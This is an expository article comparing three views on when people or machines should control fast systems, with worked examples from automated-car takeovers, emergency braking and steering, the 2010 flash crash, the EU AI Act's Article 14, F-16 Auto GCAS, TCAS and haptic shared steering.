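Most takeover experiments give every driver the same budget, often 7 s, and Mercedes-Benz allows 10 s on the road. In their 2026 review, Liang and colleagues argue against any fixed figure, because average takeover times in different experiments run from 0.69 s to 19.79 s. They propose an adaptive time budget:

$$\text{time budget} = \text{predicted takeover time} + \text{buffer}$$

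The car predicts how long this driver will need to take over on this road, then adds a buffer for the manoeuvre and any error in the prediction. It can base the prediction on the traffic, its own state, and sensors in the steering wheel and pedals, which are all well validated, according to the review. Eye-tracking cameras and heart-rate monitors are less proven.

To find out how long the buffer should be, Liang, Calvert and van Lint put 57 people in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. The car drove itself at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway while the volunteer did a memory task, pressing a button whenever a blue box returned to an earlier position. Between 30 and 60 s into each drive, three beeps and a message on the windscreen signalled the volunteer to take over, 7 s before the car would reach a crash in its lane. The volunteer had to pull out, pass the crash, pull back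 in and return control to the car. After ten minutes of practice, each person did this nine times, once for each combination of three traffic densities and three levels of the memory task.

Nobody crashed. The researchers defined the buffer as the part of the 7 s left after the volunteer's first deliberate input. Volunteers were most satisfied, felt almost no risk and braked gently when the buffer was 5 to 6 s. Their control was rushed when they finished the evasive manoeuvre less than a second after that first input.

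The experiment did not assign these buffers, though. Every budget was 7 s, so a buffer of 5 to 6 s means that the volunteer responded within 1 to 2 s. Quick responders may have done better because they were skilled or alert, or because the road was clear, rather than because they had more time left. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to vary the budget and compare people who responded equally fast.

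The paper's proposed rule is based on a different measure. After each takeover, volunteers said how much more or less time they would have liked, and most wanted more than 7 s. The rule adds 6.35 s to a predicted takeover time of up to 3 s, and 5.30 s to a longer one. A driver expected to need 2 s gets 8.35 s, and one expected to need 6 s gets 11.30 s. The allowance drops just past 3 s, so a driver predicted to need 3.1 s gets 8.40 s, almost a second less than one predicted to need 3.0 s, though an engineer could smooth this out.

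The rule's average error in matching the time budgets that volunteers wanted was 13% smaller than that of a fixed 7 s budget. However, the rule's two buffers came from the same volunteers' answers, and none of them drove with an adaptive budget. The paper also limits the method to situations that are not urgent, and says the automation should request a takeover or evade at once when another car suddenly cuts in.

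### When more time stops helping

According to Liang and colleagues' review, results improve as the time budget grows beyond the takeover time, level off, and then get worse. Drivers who get a very early request may look up, see nothing wrong, take it for a false alarm, and ignore it or go back to their phones.

The rising side of the curve has more support than the falling side. Most experiments that compared time budgets of 4 or 5 s with budgets of 7 or 8 s led to a recommendation for the longer one. For the falling side, one experiment covered budgets from 3 to 60 s, and the recommendation was 10 s, as a compromise between safety and efficiency. In another, which compared 3, 7, 11 and 15 s, the recommendation was 15 s. In a third, older drivers preferred 45 s to 15 s. The Delft experiment could not test the falling side because its longest budget was 7 s. It is fairly clear that extra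 time eventually stops helping, but less clear when it starts to do harm.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

The best-known success of making time comes from a financial market. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a fund manager's computer program began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of US shares. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts, then sold them, then passed them back and forth among themselves. This trading raised the volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster.

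By 2:45 p.m. the selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth some $1.9 billion, according to the regulators' report as quoted by Mother Jones (2010). At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and prices steadied when trading resumed. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME was praising its own safeguard, but the regulators' presentation, published by the SEC (2010), also shows the rebound starting after the pause.

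It is less clear that the pause let people step in. A falling price triggered it, not a person, and nobody stopped the faulty program. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program went on selling until 2:51. Five seconds is too short for most people to work out why a market is falling, so some of the new buying probably came from other programs. The case does show the value of a trigger outside the failing program, which the car that mistakes a lorry for sky lacks.

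The pause did not fully restore the market. FIA, the futures industry's association, reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but that far fewer orders were waiting than before. The pause covered only futures, and buyers of many individual shares disappeared at about the same time. Official advisers later judged that the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after big news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

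US exchanges have since added longer pauses. Each share must now trade within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5% either way during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes, long enough for a person to read the news and telephone someone. The whole market normally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, again at 13%, and closes for the day at 20%. These pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 the bands triggered more than 1,200 of them, and funds that held the paused shares became hard to price.

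### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written a version of this view into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that halts it in a safe state.

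The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed even if the technical standards come late. As of 20 November 2026, the Commission had not adopted its final guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

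Many fast machines will never come under Article 14 directly. Cars and aircraft have their own safety laws, and only a few of the AI Act's articles apply to them. The 2026 regulation moved machinery, including factory robots, into the same group, and the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028. The Act does not cover military systems. Of the fast machines described so far, a medical exoskeleton with an AI controller is the most likely to fall directly under Article 14.

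Suppose such an exoskeleton steadies its wearer within 0.2 s of a stumble. On a strict reading of the law, the overseer must be able to override the machine "in any particular situation", but nobody could do so before the push was over. *AI Agents Under EU Law* leans this way for software, calling for real-time intervention before an agent does anything irreversible. On a looser reading, the law requires oversight of the system while it is in use, not of every action. A therapist who adjusts the device, watches how it behaves over a session and can switch it off between steps would be enough.

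The words "as appropriate and proportionate" favour the looser reading, but no court has yet had to choose between the two. Baum and Laux would accept an overseer only if that person has the training and position to monitor the system and substantially reduce its risks. They leave open whether settings chosen in advance can meet that test. A strict reading could also harm the overseer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites the legal scholar Fink's warning that such an overseer may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they had no realistic way to prevent.

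### The price of waiting

Waiting for a person is worthwhile only if that person prevents more harm than the delay causes. Say that a share *p* of the machine's actions are mistaken and that the person catches a share *q* of those in time. A mistaken action does harm *H*, and waiting adds harm *D* whenever the machine was right. The wait then pays if

$$p \times q \times H > (1 - p) \times D$$

If *H* and *D* are equal and the person catches half of the mistakes, waiting is worthwhile only if the machine is wrong more than two times out of three. If a mistaken action is 100 times as harmful as a delay, it is worthwhile even when the machine is wrong only 2% of the time. This is one reason people demand human control more strongly for weapons than for brakes. The formula slightly overstates the benefit of human review because it ignores the times when the person vetoes a correct action.

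Pausing a market for five seconds, or braking gently when the obstacle is still 7 s away, adds very little harm. But when the obstacle is 2.0 s away, giving a person even one second to veto the braking makes the crash far worse than braking at once. To defend the view in that case, its supporters must either find a way to give a person time that barely delays the braking, or show that such cars brake by mistake so often, and so dangerously, that the delay is safer.

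## View two: the machine should act alone in the last seconds

People who hold the second view conclude from the two-second emergency that the car should act by itself, without waiting for its driver, and give control back once the danger has passed. This is a form of traded control, in which person and machine do the same task at different times. Unlike in takeover experiments, where the car hands the task to a driver who may not be ready, here the machine takes the task, so the rescue doesn't depend on the driver's readiness.

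### Is human-centred automation a contradiction?

Sheridan (1995), one of the founders of supervisory control, made an early argument for this view in *Human centered automation*. The paper points out that people may perform badly in the roles it was fashionable to give them, which were monitoring the automation, supervising it and stepping in when it fails. Its subtitle is "oxymoron or common sense". Human-centred automation could be called an oxymoron because automating a task means getting it done without a person, so the more a system depends on a person, the less automatic it is.

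As a point about words, this proves little, because "human-centred" can also mean that a system serves people's interests, as an automatic brake does without anyone pressing the pedal. The claim about performance matters more. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, cite Sheridan's point that human input can be slow and unreliable, and say that operators of high-speed trains and nuclear power plants must therefore keep their hands off in critical situations.

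Their paper grew out of a debate that the three researchers staged for students over ten years. David Abbink argued that driver and car should steer together, and Joost de Winter argued for traded control. De Winter's best evidence was a 2020 driving-simulator experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, in which a car steered itself round a pedestrian. In one version the automation had sole control, because the experimenters had disconnected the steering wheel from the car's wheels. In two others a motor pushed the steering wheel towards the safe path, strongly in one and weakly in the other, and the driver could push back. The experimenters also made the automation fail in some trials, either by doing nothing or by steering into oncoming traffic.

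De Winter then supposed that the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. From the crash rates in the experiment, he estimated 10 collisions per 1,000 emergencies for the automation alone, 55 with the strong push and 228 with the weak one. The automation's 10 collisions are the 10 emergencies in which it steered the wrong way. At most 10 of the collisions with the strong push could have come from those emergencies, so at least 45 would have happened while the car was steering correctly. With the weak push, at least 218 would have, more than one in five. By de Winter's estimate, the automation alone would still crash less often if it steered the wrong way in a quarter of all emergencies.

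The estimate covers only emergencies, though, and drivers spend nearly all their time outside them. A system that can take over the steering can also do so when nothing is wrong, and a driver with a disconnected wheel could not stop it. De Winter also assumed the 1% failure rate rather than measuring it.

Abbink replied that automatic emergency braking does not belong in the debate, because it acts only when the driver can no longer do anything, and nobody holds down the accelerator trusting the brakes to save them. De Winter called this a debating fallacy, since it protects a theory by excluding the counterexample. Both men accept automatic brakes, but they disagree about whether the success of those brakes is evidence about the ordinary driving that comes before an emergency.

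Petermeijer, who moderated, explained why braking is a favourable case for letting the machine act alone. It is fairly easy to tell that a crash is about to happen, hard braking is then the best response, and doing nothing guarantees a bad outcome. Swerving is less favourable because a car that swerves can hit somebody who was in no danger.

In *Automation as alien*, a later article for an air traffic control magazine, Sheridan (2014) writes that if a person has to act within a well-defined time window, "automation had better take control", at least to buy time for the person to recover. He doubts whether designers can define such windows well, and asks how long the machine should wait before seizing control. For a car heading towards an obstacle, much of the answer comes from basic mechanics.

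### The last moment to brake and the last moment to steer

Rearranging the earlier condition for stopping in time, *a* ≥ *v*/2*T*, gives the last moment to brake. For a car at speed *v* that slows at a steady rate *a*, it comes this many seconds before impact:

$$t_{\text{brake}} = \frac{v}{2a}$$

To steer round the obstacle, the car must move sideways by some distance *y*. With a sideways acceleration of *a*ᵧ, it moves ½*a*ᵧ*t*² metres sideways in *t* seconds. The last moment to steer is therefore

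$$t_{\text{steer}} = \sqrt{\frac{2y}{a_y}}$$

Only the first formula depends on speed. Suppose the car can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate sideways at 6 m/s², and has to move 2 m sideways to miss the obstacle. The last moment to steer is then 0.82 s before impact at any speed, while the last moment to brake comes earlier at higher speeds. The two coincide at about 13 m/s (47 km/h). Above that speed, the car can still steer around the obstacle after it is too late to brake.

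| Speed | Last moment to brake | Last moment to steer | Impact speed if hard braking starts only at the last moment to steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 0.50 s | 0.82 s | no impact |
| 13 m/s | 0.81 s | 0.82 s | no impact |
| 20 m/s | 1.25 s | 0.82 s | 11.8 m/s |
| 30 m/s | 1.88 s | 0.82 s | 22.5 m/s |

This gap is one reason why automatic brakes act late. A driver 1.5 s away from a stationary lorry at 30 m/s may be looking at a phone, or may be about to pull out and pass it. If the car brakes hard at 1.88 s, it disrupts a manoeuvre that the overtaking driver had under control. *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (2023) accounts for this in the timing by calculating whether the driver could still comfortably avoid the car ahead by braking or steering. Abbink gave 0.8 s before impact as an example of when emergency braking engages, which is very close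 to the last moment to steer in the table.

As the last column shows, a car travelling at 30 m/s that holds back until its driver can no longer steer clear hits the obstacle with 56% of its original energy, although braking about a second earlier would have prevented the crash. Designers can reduce the impact by having the car brake gently first. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) simulated four algorithms for protecting pedestrians and cyclists, all of which began braking at 4 m/s² between 1.5 and 0.5 s before impact and reserved 9 m/s² for the emergency.

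The four algorithms differed in when they treated a situation as an emergency. One used only the time left before a collision. Another also waited until the car could no longer swerve clear, and a third also waited until neither the car nor the cyclist could swerve clear. The fourth steered by itself if braking would not be enough, and braked to soften the impact if steering would fail too.

A car that can steer itself can wait even longer, because at high speed it can still swerve after it is too late to brake. In *Collision avoidance with automatic braking and swerving*, Ackermann, Isermann and colleagues describe a system that intervenes as late as possible if the driver does nothing. At the last moment to brake, it predicts whether the next lane will be free at the last moment to steer. If so, it leaves the driver alone until then and swerves only if it has to. If another car will be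 in the way, it brakes at once. In one simulation, a car doing 100 km/h approached another doing 25 km/h from behind and swerved 1.2 s after the last moment to brake, though the designers had assumed weak brakes to make this delay easier to see.

The crossover speed depends heavily on the assumptions. Ackermann and colleagues assume strong brakes, good grip and a full lane change of 3.6 m, and get 19.9 m/s instead of 13 m/s. This example omits the 0.1 s they allow for the steering to take effect, and including it raises the crossover to 21.9 m/s.

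*Study of the Application of Steering Support Systems*, by Esquer, Aparicio and colleagues, simulated a compact car in more detail, with a delay before the brakes take effect and limits on how far and how fast the steering wheel can turn. Below 30 km/h, braking could start later than steering and still work. Above 60 km/h, steering could start later. In between, which could start later depended on how far sideways the car had to go. The simple steering formula fails at low speed, because a slow car can't turn sharply enough to reach the assumed sideways acceleration.

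The advantage of steering was also small in some cases. At 60 km/h, with a stationary car ahead, the last moment to steer was 1.01 s before impact and the last moment to brake was 1.09 s. When a pedestrian ran into the road, swerving failed at every speed, while braking worked up to 40 km/h. Braking too late to prevent a collision still makes it milder, but swerving too late may not. Van der Ploeg, Wouters and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System*, address part of the problem by letting the car replan its path during the swerve as its measurements change. They tested the system in simulation and in the field.

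The same arithmetic shows when a warning can help. *Optimizing Collision Warnings* proposes starting from the last moment to brake and counting back by the driver's average reaction time plus the lag of the brakes. With a reaction time of 1.0 s and a lag of 0.2 s, a car at 30 m/s must warn its driver about 3.1 s, or 92 m, before the obstacle.

### Auto GCAS

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity over Arizona. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the turn became a dive and the jet fell from over 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another jet radioed the student three times to recover, and a cockpit voice ordered "pull up", but the unconscious student could not respond. At about the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision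 Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 ft above the ground.

The system works out the aircraft's position from GPS and its altitude, and compares it with a digital terrain map stored on board. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and does nothing as long as that path clears the terrain by a safety margin. *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article in a US Air Force magazine, says the system prompts the pilot when a crash looks likely and takes control if the pilot does not act. It rolls the aircraft, pulls up at 5 g, and returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

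The F-16 version has only this one manoeuvre, though a more complex system could compute the best escape for each situation. Having only one lets engineers test it thoroughly and lets the computer choose it quickly. Pilots also recognise it, because they are trained to respond the same way.

To decide when the system should act, its developers needed to know when a good pilot would. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at different speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers measured "time available", which is zero when a recovery would just scrape the ground. They used the pilots' behaviour and ratings to choose a limit of 1.5 s. A recovery that begins with less than 1.5 s available does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. This gives one answer to Sheridan's question of how long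 the machine should wait. It waits until a competent person would have acted, so the two hardly ever compete for control.

The developers ranked their requirements in an unexpected order, with preventing collisions last:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or put it out of control. It stays inactive during aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, and when a part that it relies on has failed.
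2. **Do not interfere.** It must not act during landings or get in the way of low flying, air combat or close formation. The pilot can turn it off, or choose a setting with smaller safety margins for flying near the ground.
3. **Prevent collisions.** Only then comes the purpose of the whole system.

The machine acts without the pilot's approval, but the pilot can interrupt a recovery or start one by hand.

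This order means the system will let an aircraft crash if its own navigation has failed, because a bad reading could make it roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. It also means a disoriented pilot who wrongly believes the wings are level could interrupt a recovery that was saving them. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues nevertheless report that the order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

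Auto GCAS took a long time to reach the fleet. Shapiro reports that it was fully working in the early 1990s, but that the programme then stopped. In 2003 the Air Force asked Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, to review it. Mapes added flying hours to the accident data and found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or lost the ability to react, not because of combat or mechanical failure. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying into the ground. In tests that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, and by 2023, according to Hobbs and Li, it had saved 13 pilots.

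### Run-time assurance

Auto GCAS follows a general pattern that engineers call run-time assurance. A primary controller normally operates the system. It can be a pilot, a conventional program or a neural network that nobody knows how to check fully. A simple backup controller can perform a manoeuvre that leads to safety. Many times a second, a monitor checks whether that manoeuvre would still succeed, and it switches to the backup controller just before the manoeuvre would no longer work.

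In this scheme, a system is safe only if it can still avoid a crash. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has hit nothing, but it is already unsafe because no driver or machine can stop it in time. A car is safe only while its distance from the wall is at least its stopping distance.

The car in the opening example is 60 m from a wall, travelling at 30 m/s, and needs 56.25 m to stop. Suppose a monitor checks it every 0.1 s. If the driver keeps going, the car will be 57 m from the wall at the next check and could still stop from there, so the monitor does nothing. At 57 m, another 0.1 s would bring the car to 54 m, which is too close, so the monitor brakes immediately. If the brakes respond at once, the car stops 0.75 m from the wall. The monitor never allows a step after which the backup would fail, so a working backup always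 exists, whatever the driver does.

This makes the engineers' job much smaller. They have to prove that the monitor, the switch and the backup work, but they can improve or replace the primary controller without repeating the proof. The arrangement also reverses supervisory control, because the machine does the monitoring instead of a person.

The guarantee holds only if the monitor's assumptions about the world are right. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 112.5 m to stop. The monitor would still start braking at 57 m, and the car would hit the wall at 21 m/s. Engineers can design the monitor for the worst road, but then on a dry road it starts braking at more than twice the necessary distance, when the driver still has plenty of time to act. Better sensors reduce this conflict between safety and interference, but the mathematics does not remove it.

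Designers also have to decide when the machine gives control back. If it does so as soon as the car is safe, a driver pressing the accelerator may trigger the brakes again at once, and control can switch rapidly between driver and machine. Auto GCAS avoids this by keeping control until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

Avoiding two dangers at once is harder, because a jet escaping from another aircraft must not fly into a hillside. Separate systems might steer the jet away from the more urgent threat and into the other, so the Air Force has combined ground and air collision avoidance in one system, Auto ICAS, which rules out escapes that would hit the ground. Combining them improves the choice of manoeuvre but takes more money and time. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues advise against run-time assurance where engineers can test a simple controller thoroughly, because the monitor adds parts that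 can fail and ways for an attacker to get in.

### Collision advisories between aircraft

On airliners, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) decides how to avoid another aircraft, and the pilots carry out the decision. TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. It calculates the distance from the delay before each reply and the closing speed from the change in distance, then divides distance by closing speed to get the time left. At cruising height, TCAS alerts the pilots to the other aircraft about 48 s before the closest approach, and about 35 s before it, a voice tells them to climb or descend. The two aircraft's systems coordinate by radio, so that if one crew hears "climb", the other hears "descend".

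TCAS works out for the pilots whether the paths cross and which way to go, two steps that take 9 of the 12.5 s in the FAA's breakdown of a pilot's response. Its designers assumed that pilots would start the manoeuvre within 5 s. An aircraft that then climbs at 1,500 ft per minute for 30 s gains about 750 ft, while the other loses as much.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet were both flying at 36,000 ft near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was working two screens while technicians serviced part of the equipment. The controller noticed the conflict 43 s before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. A Tupolev pilot pointed out that the system said "climb", but the controller repeated the instruction to descend, and the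 crew obeyed. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided at about 35,000 ft, killing all 71 people on board.

If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. The controller was slower than TCAS and did not know which advisories it had given the crews. Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines jets had narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction instead of the same kind of advisory. The German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the Russian crew had no clear instruction on whether to obey TCAS or the controller.

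In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body for air travel, strengthened the rule. Pilots must follow the advisory at once, even when a controller says the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre against it. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must stop giving them instructions until the conflict is over. These rules transfer the decision from two people who may disagree to two machines that coordinate with each other.

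Machines can still give the wrong advice when people do not act as expected. The TCAS software of 2002 reversed its advice in some situations, but not when both aircraft were descending as they did at Überlingen. A later version, 7.1, can detect that two aircraft are still converging vertically despite its advice and tell one crew to go the other way.

Airbus has since automated the manoeuvre as well. In 2009 European regulators approved a function for the A380 that lets the autopilot fly the advisory, and Airbus later offered it on other models. Before that, pilots normally had to disconnect the autopilot and climb or descend by hand, which took time, and some overdid it or went the wrong way. With the new function, pilots monitor the manoeuvre and can still disconnect the autopilot. A crew in the Tupolev's position could therefore still override it to obey a controller, so the rule about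 whom to follow matters even when the autopilot is flying.

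## View three: person and machine should steer together

David Abbink, de Winter's opponent in the debates, accepts automatic brakes. He objects to the rest of the drive, when the car steers itself and the driver only watches but is still legally responsible. Abbink blames the resulting crashes on the decision to pass the whole task back and forth between driver and car. He wants them to steer together instead.

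### The case against handing over

De Winter and colleagues describe six ways automation goes wrong. Two are the loss of skill and the loss of awareness that Bainbridge described. Drivers may also have too little to do for hours and then far too much for a few seconds. Some trust the system too far and pick up a phone, some use the extra safety to drive faster, and others find it so annoying that they turn it off. Abbink agrees with the list but says these problems come from traded control, not from automation itself.

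The evidence that skills fade is more limited than the rest, because few people will agree to give up a task for years so that researchers can test them afterwards. In a 1958 experiment, volunteers who had learned to hold a model aeroplane steady returned after one or two years and did worse for about 15 minutes before recovering, but a driver who has to take over within seconds doesn't have that long.

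Airlines manage with traded control because they select and train their pilots, pair them up and give them checklists, and because pilots usually have more time to respond. Even so, autopilots that disengage when they reach their limits may bring the pilot back "at the worst possible time" (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2020, *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*). Abbink expects worse problems on the road, where automation reaches its limits more often and amateur drivers have less time to respond.

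Abbink makes a large exception for systems reliable enough that the manufacturer takes responsibility while they are driving. For these, he thinks traded control is best. Waymo's driverless taxis therefore fall outside his argument, although in 2022 he was sceptical about how far such cars could go without human help. He has in mind cars that require the driver to supervise continuously, as most automated-driving systems on sale still do, according to *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026).

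### Forces that a driver can follow or resist

In haptic (touch-based) shared control, a motor adds force to a steering wheel, stick or pedal that the person is also moving. In a car, the steering wheel stays connected to the front wheels. The driver can feel from the force which way the automation is steering, and can either relax and let the motor turn the wheel or grip it and steer the other way without switching the automation off.

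Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017), in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, used a typical design. Their software predicts where the car will be in 0.7 s. It works out how far the car will then be from the middle of the lane (*e*) and how far its direction will be off (*h*), and sets the motor's turning force *T* accordingly:

$$T = K\,(P\,e + D\,h)$$

The constants *K*, *P* and *D* determine how hard the motor pushes for a given error. With the settings in this experiment, the motor's torque averaged 0.21 newton metres and the driver's averaged 0.76, so the driver could easily overpower the motor.

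The same idea works for speed. Abbink's laboratory used the calculations behind adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, to make the accelerator pedal push back. Drivers with this pedal kept larger safety margins and responded faster when the automation failed.

Shared control has a narrower meaning here than in much of the literature. It covers only tasks that either the person or the machine could do alone under the right conditions. A warning light doesn't qualify, because the driver still does all the steering. The computers that keep some unstable military aircraft in the air don't qualify either, because no pilot could do that alone.

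Supporters compare shared steering to riding a horse. The rider guides the horse with the reins, while the horse watches its own footing and avoids danger. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* explains that in a car, the steering system takes the place of the reins. In *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation*, Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008) based a prototype with two settings on this comparison. On a "tight rein" the driver does most of the driving and feels light forces, and on a "loose rein" the automation pushes much harder and the driver only guides it.

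De Winter replies that horse riding takes considerable skill and injures many people, and that the comparison doesn't tell an engineer how to build anything.

### Blending commands and inferring the goal

A person who steers a distant robot with a joystick has no mechanical link to its wheels, so software can combine the two commands before the robot moves. Engineers call this input blending:

$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{person}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{machine}}$$

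The robot carries out the command *u*, and *α* is the machine's share, from 0 (the person decides everything) to 1 (the machine does).

Suppose an operator is driving a delivery robot towards two gates, one 20° to the left and the other 20° to the right. The operator points the joystick 8° left. If the software assumes that the operator wants the left gate, its own command is 20° left. With *α* = 0.25, the robot goes 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 20 = 11° left.

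The machine's share should depend on how likely that assumption is to be right. Say the software starts with even odds, and each joystick reading is twice as likely from an operator heading for the left gate as from one heading for the right. The odds in favor of the left gate then double with every reading. A simple rule sets *α* = 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability of the more likely gate, so the machine has no influence at even odds and full influence at certainty.

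| Joystick readings so far | Probability of the left gate | *α* | Robot's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 8.0° left |
| 1 | 67% | 0.33 | 12.0° left |
| 2 | 80% | 0.60 | 15.2° left |
| 3 | 89% | 0.78 | 17.3° left |

This goes wrong if the operator wants to steer towards a customer standing 8° to the left instead of either gate. The software has only the two gates on its list of goals, so its confidence rises anyway. After three readings, the operator would have to point the joystick 34° to the *right* to make the robot go 8° left, at least until the software revised its estimate.

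Blending can fail even when both commands are good. Suppose a post stands 2 m straight ahead, and the robot will hit it unless the robot's centre passes at least 0.4 m to one side. The operator steers 20° left and the machine 20° right. Either command alone would put the robot's centre 0.73 m to the side of the post. With *α* = 0.3, the robot goes 8° left, which puts its centre only 0.28 m to the side, and it hits the post. Any *α* between about 0.22 and 0.78 causes a collision, so the operator and machine have to agree on a side before they can usefully share the steering.

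In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues reviewed 195 robotics papers from 2020 to 2024. They counted 32 that used input blending, 22 that inferred the person's goal, and 20 that used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a score. The number using reinforcement learning grew sharply in 2024. Learned systems can work without a hand-written list of goals, because engineers train them to predict a suitable action directly from the person's inputs and the robot's surroundings. They can still misread an operator who does something rare in the training data. User studies in this field are small, with a median of 10 participants among those that had more than two.

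In *AURA*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) trained such a system for delivery robots on 50 hours of recordings of people steering robots along pavements, plus other researchers' data. The operator can type an instruction, draw a path on the camera picture, or use an arrow to set speed and direction. The software works out what the instruction means in that scene and steers the robot. Operators had to step in more than 44% less often.

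Ma and colleagues argue that sharing low-level controls tires people, because they have to work at the machine's pace. They propose that the operator give instructions instead, which is closer to supervisory control than to Abbink's approach, where person and machine steer the same wheel together. This suits a robot that can wait on the pavement for guidance, but an operator has no time to draw a path in the last second before a crash.

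### A failure in a curve

The best-known evidence for Abbink's view comes from a German driving simulator, where Flemisch and colleagues had ten people steer with a stick along a winding two-way road with a 50 km/h limit. In the fully automated mode, the car did everything and the driver could let go. In the loose-rein mode, the stick pushed strongly in the right direction, but the driver had to add some force in curves. At the end of each person's last run, the automation failed in a curve. All five drivers in the fully automated mode left the road, while the five who were sharing control stayed on it, although some strayed briefly into the opposite lane.

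If five of the ten drivers were going to leave the road in either mode, random assignment would have put all five in the fully automated group only once in 252 times. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but Flemisch and colleagues call their data preliminary and advise caution. Drivers in the fully automated mode could also take their hands off the stick, so the result may show the value of having hands on the controls more than the value of shared forces. A third group, holding a stick that the car moved by itself, would have helped to separate these two explanations.

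De Winter and colleagues describe the failure as silent, but the original paper reports a warning sound. The drivers using full automation left the road despite this warning, and the experiment did not test failures without one.

De Winter objects that a complete failure just before a curve is rare, and that investigators study serious crashes and engineers then remove the cause. Abbink points out that owners of cars already on sale have reported failures without warning and hard braking with nothing ahead. Steering guidance that fails can also leave its user worse off. Melman and colleagues cite a simulator study in which drivers swerved dangerously from side to side after the guidance stopped working just before a curve.

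When the guidance works, it can help even with little time left. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites an experiment by Mulder and Abbink in which drivers who were 1.4 s from reaching an obstacle hit it 15.2% of the time with haptic shared control and 21.2% without it. But in the emergency steering experiment that de Winter relies on, working automation did better still without the driver.

### Small gains and faster driving

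De Winter calls the benefits of haptic shared control in ordinary driving modest. An experiment by Melman and colleagues supports him and shows how drivers can use up the benefit. Their 24 volunteers drove a simulated car 1.8 m wide for 13.9 km along a lane 2.2 m wide, with cones on both sides. Each person drove without guidance and with three kinds of it. The first was continuous. The second was the same up to 125 km/h, then faded to nothing at 130 km/h. The third acted only when the software predicted that the car would be more than 0.2 m from the middle of the lane.

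| | No guidance | Continuous | Fades out at high speed | Only after drifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 105.7 km/h | 113.3 km/h | 106.4 km/h | 108.3 km/h |
| Time above 125 km/h | 9.8% | 23.8% | 5.3% | 13.4% |
| Average distance from lane centre | 8.7 cm | 7.4 cm | 7.4 cm | 8.6 cm |
| Time outside the lane | 7.2% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 48 | 33 | 33 | 42 |

Continuous guidance brought drivers only 1.3 cm closer to the middle on average, but more than halved the time they spent outside the lane. The average changed little because drivers leave the lane only when they make an occasional large error. In another simulator study, on a wider road, the average distance from the middle fell from 23 cm to 14 or 16 cm, depending on the type of guidance.

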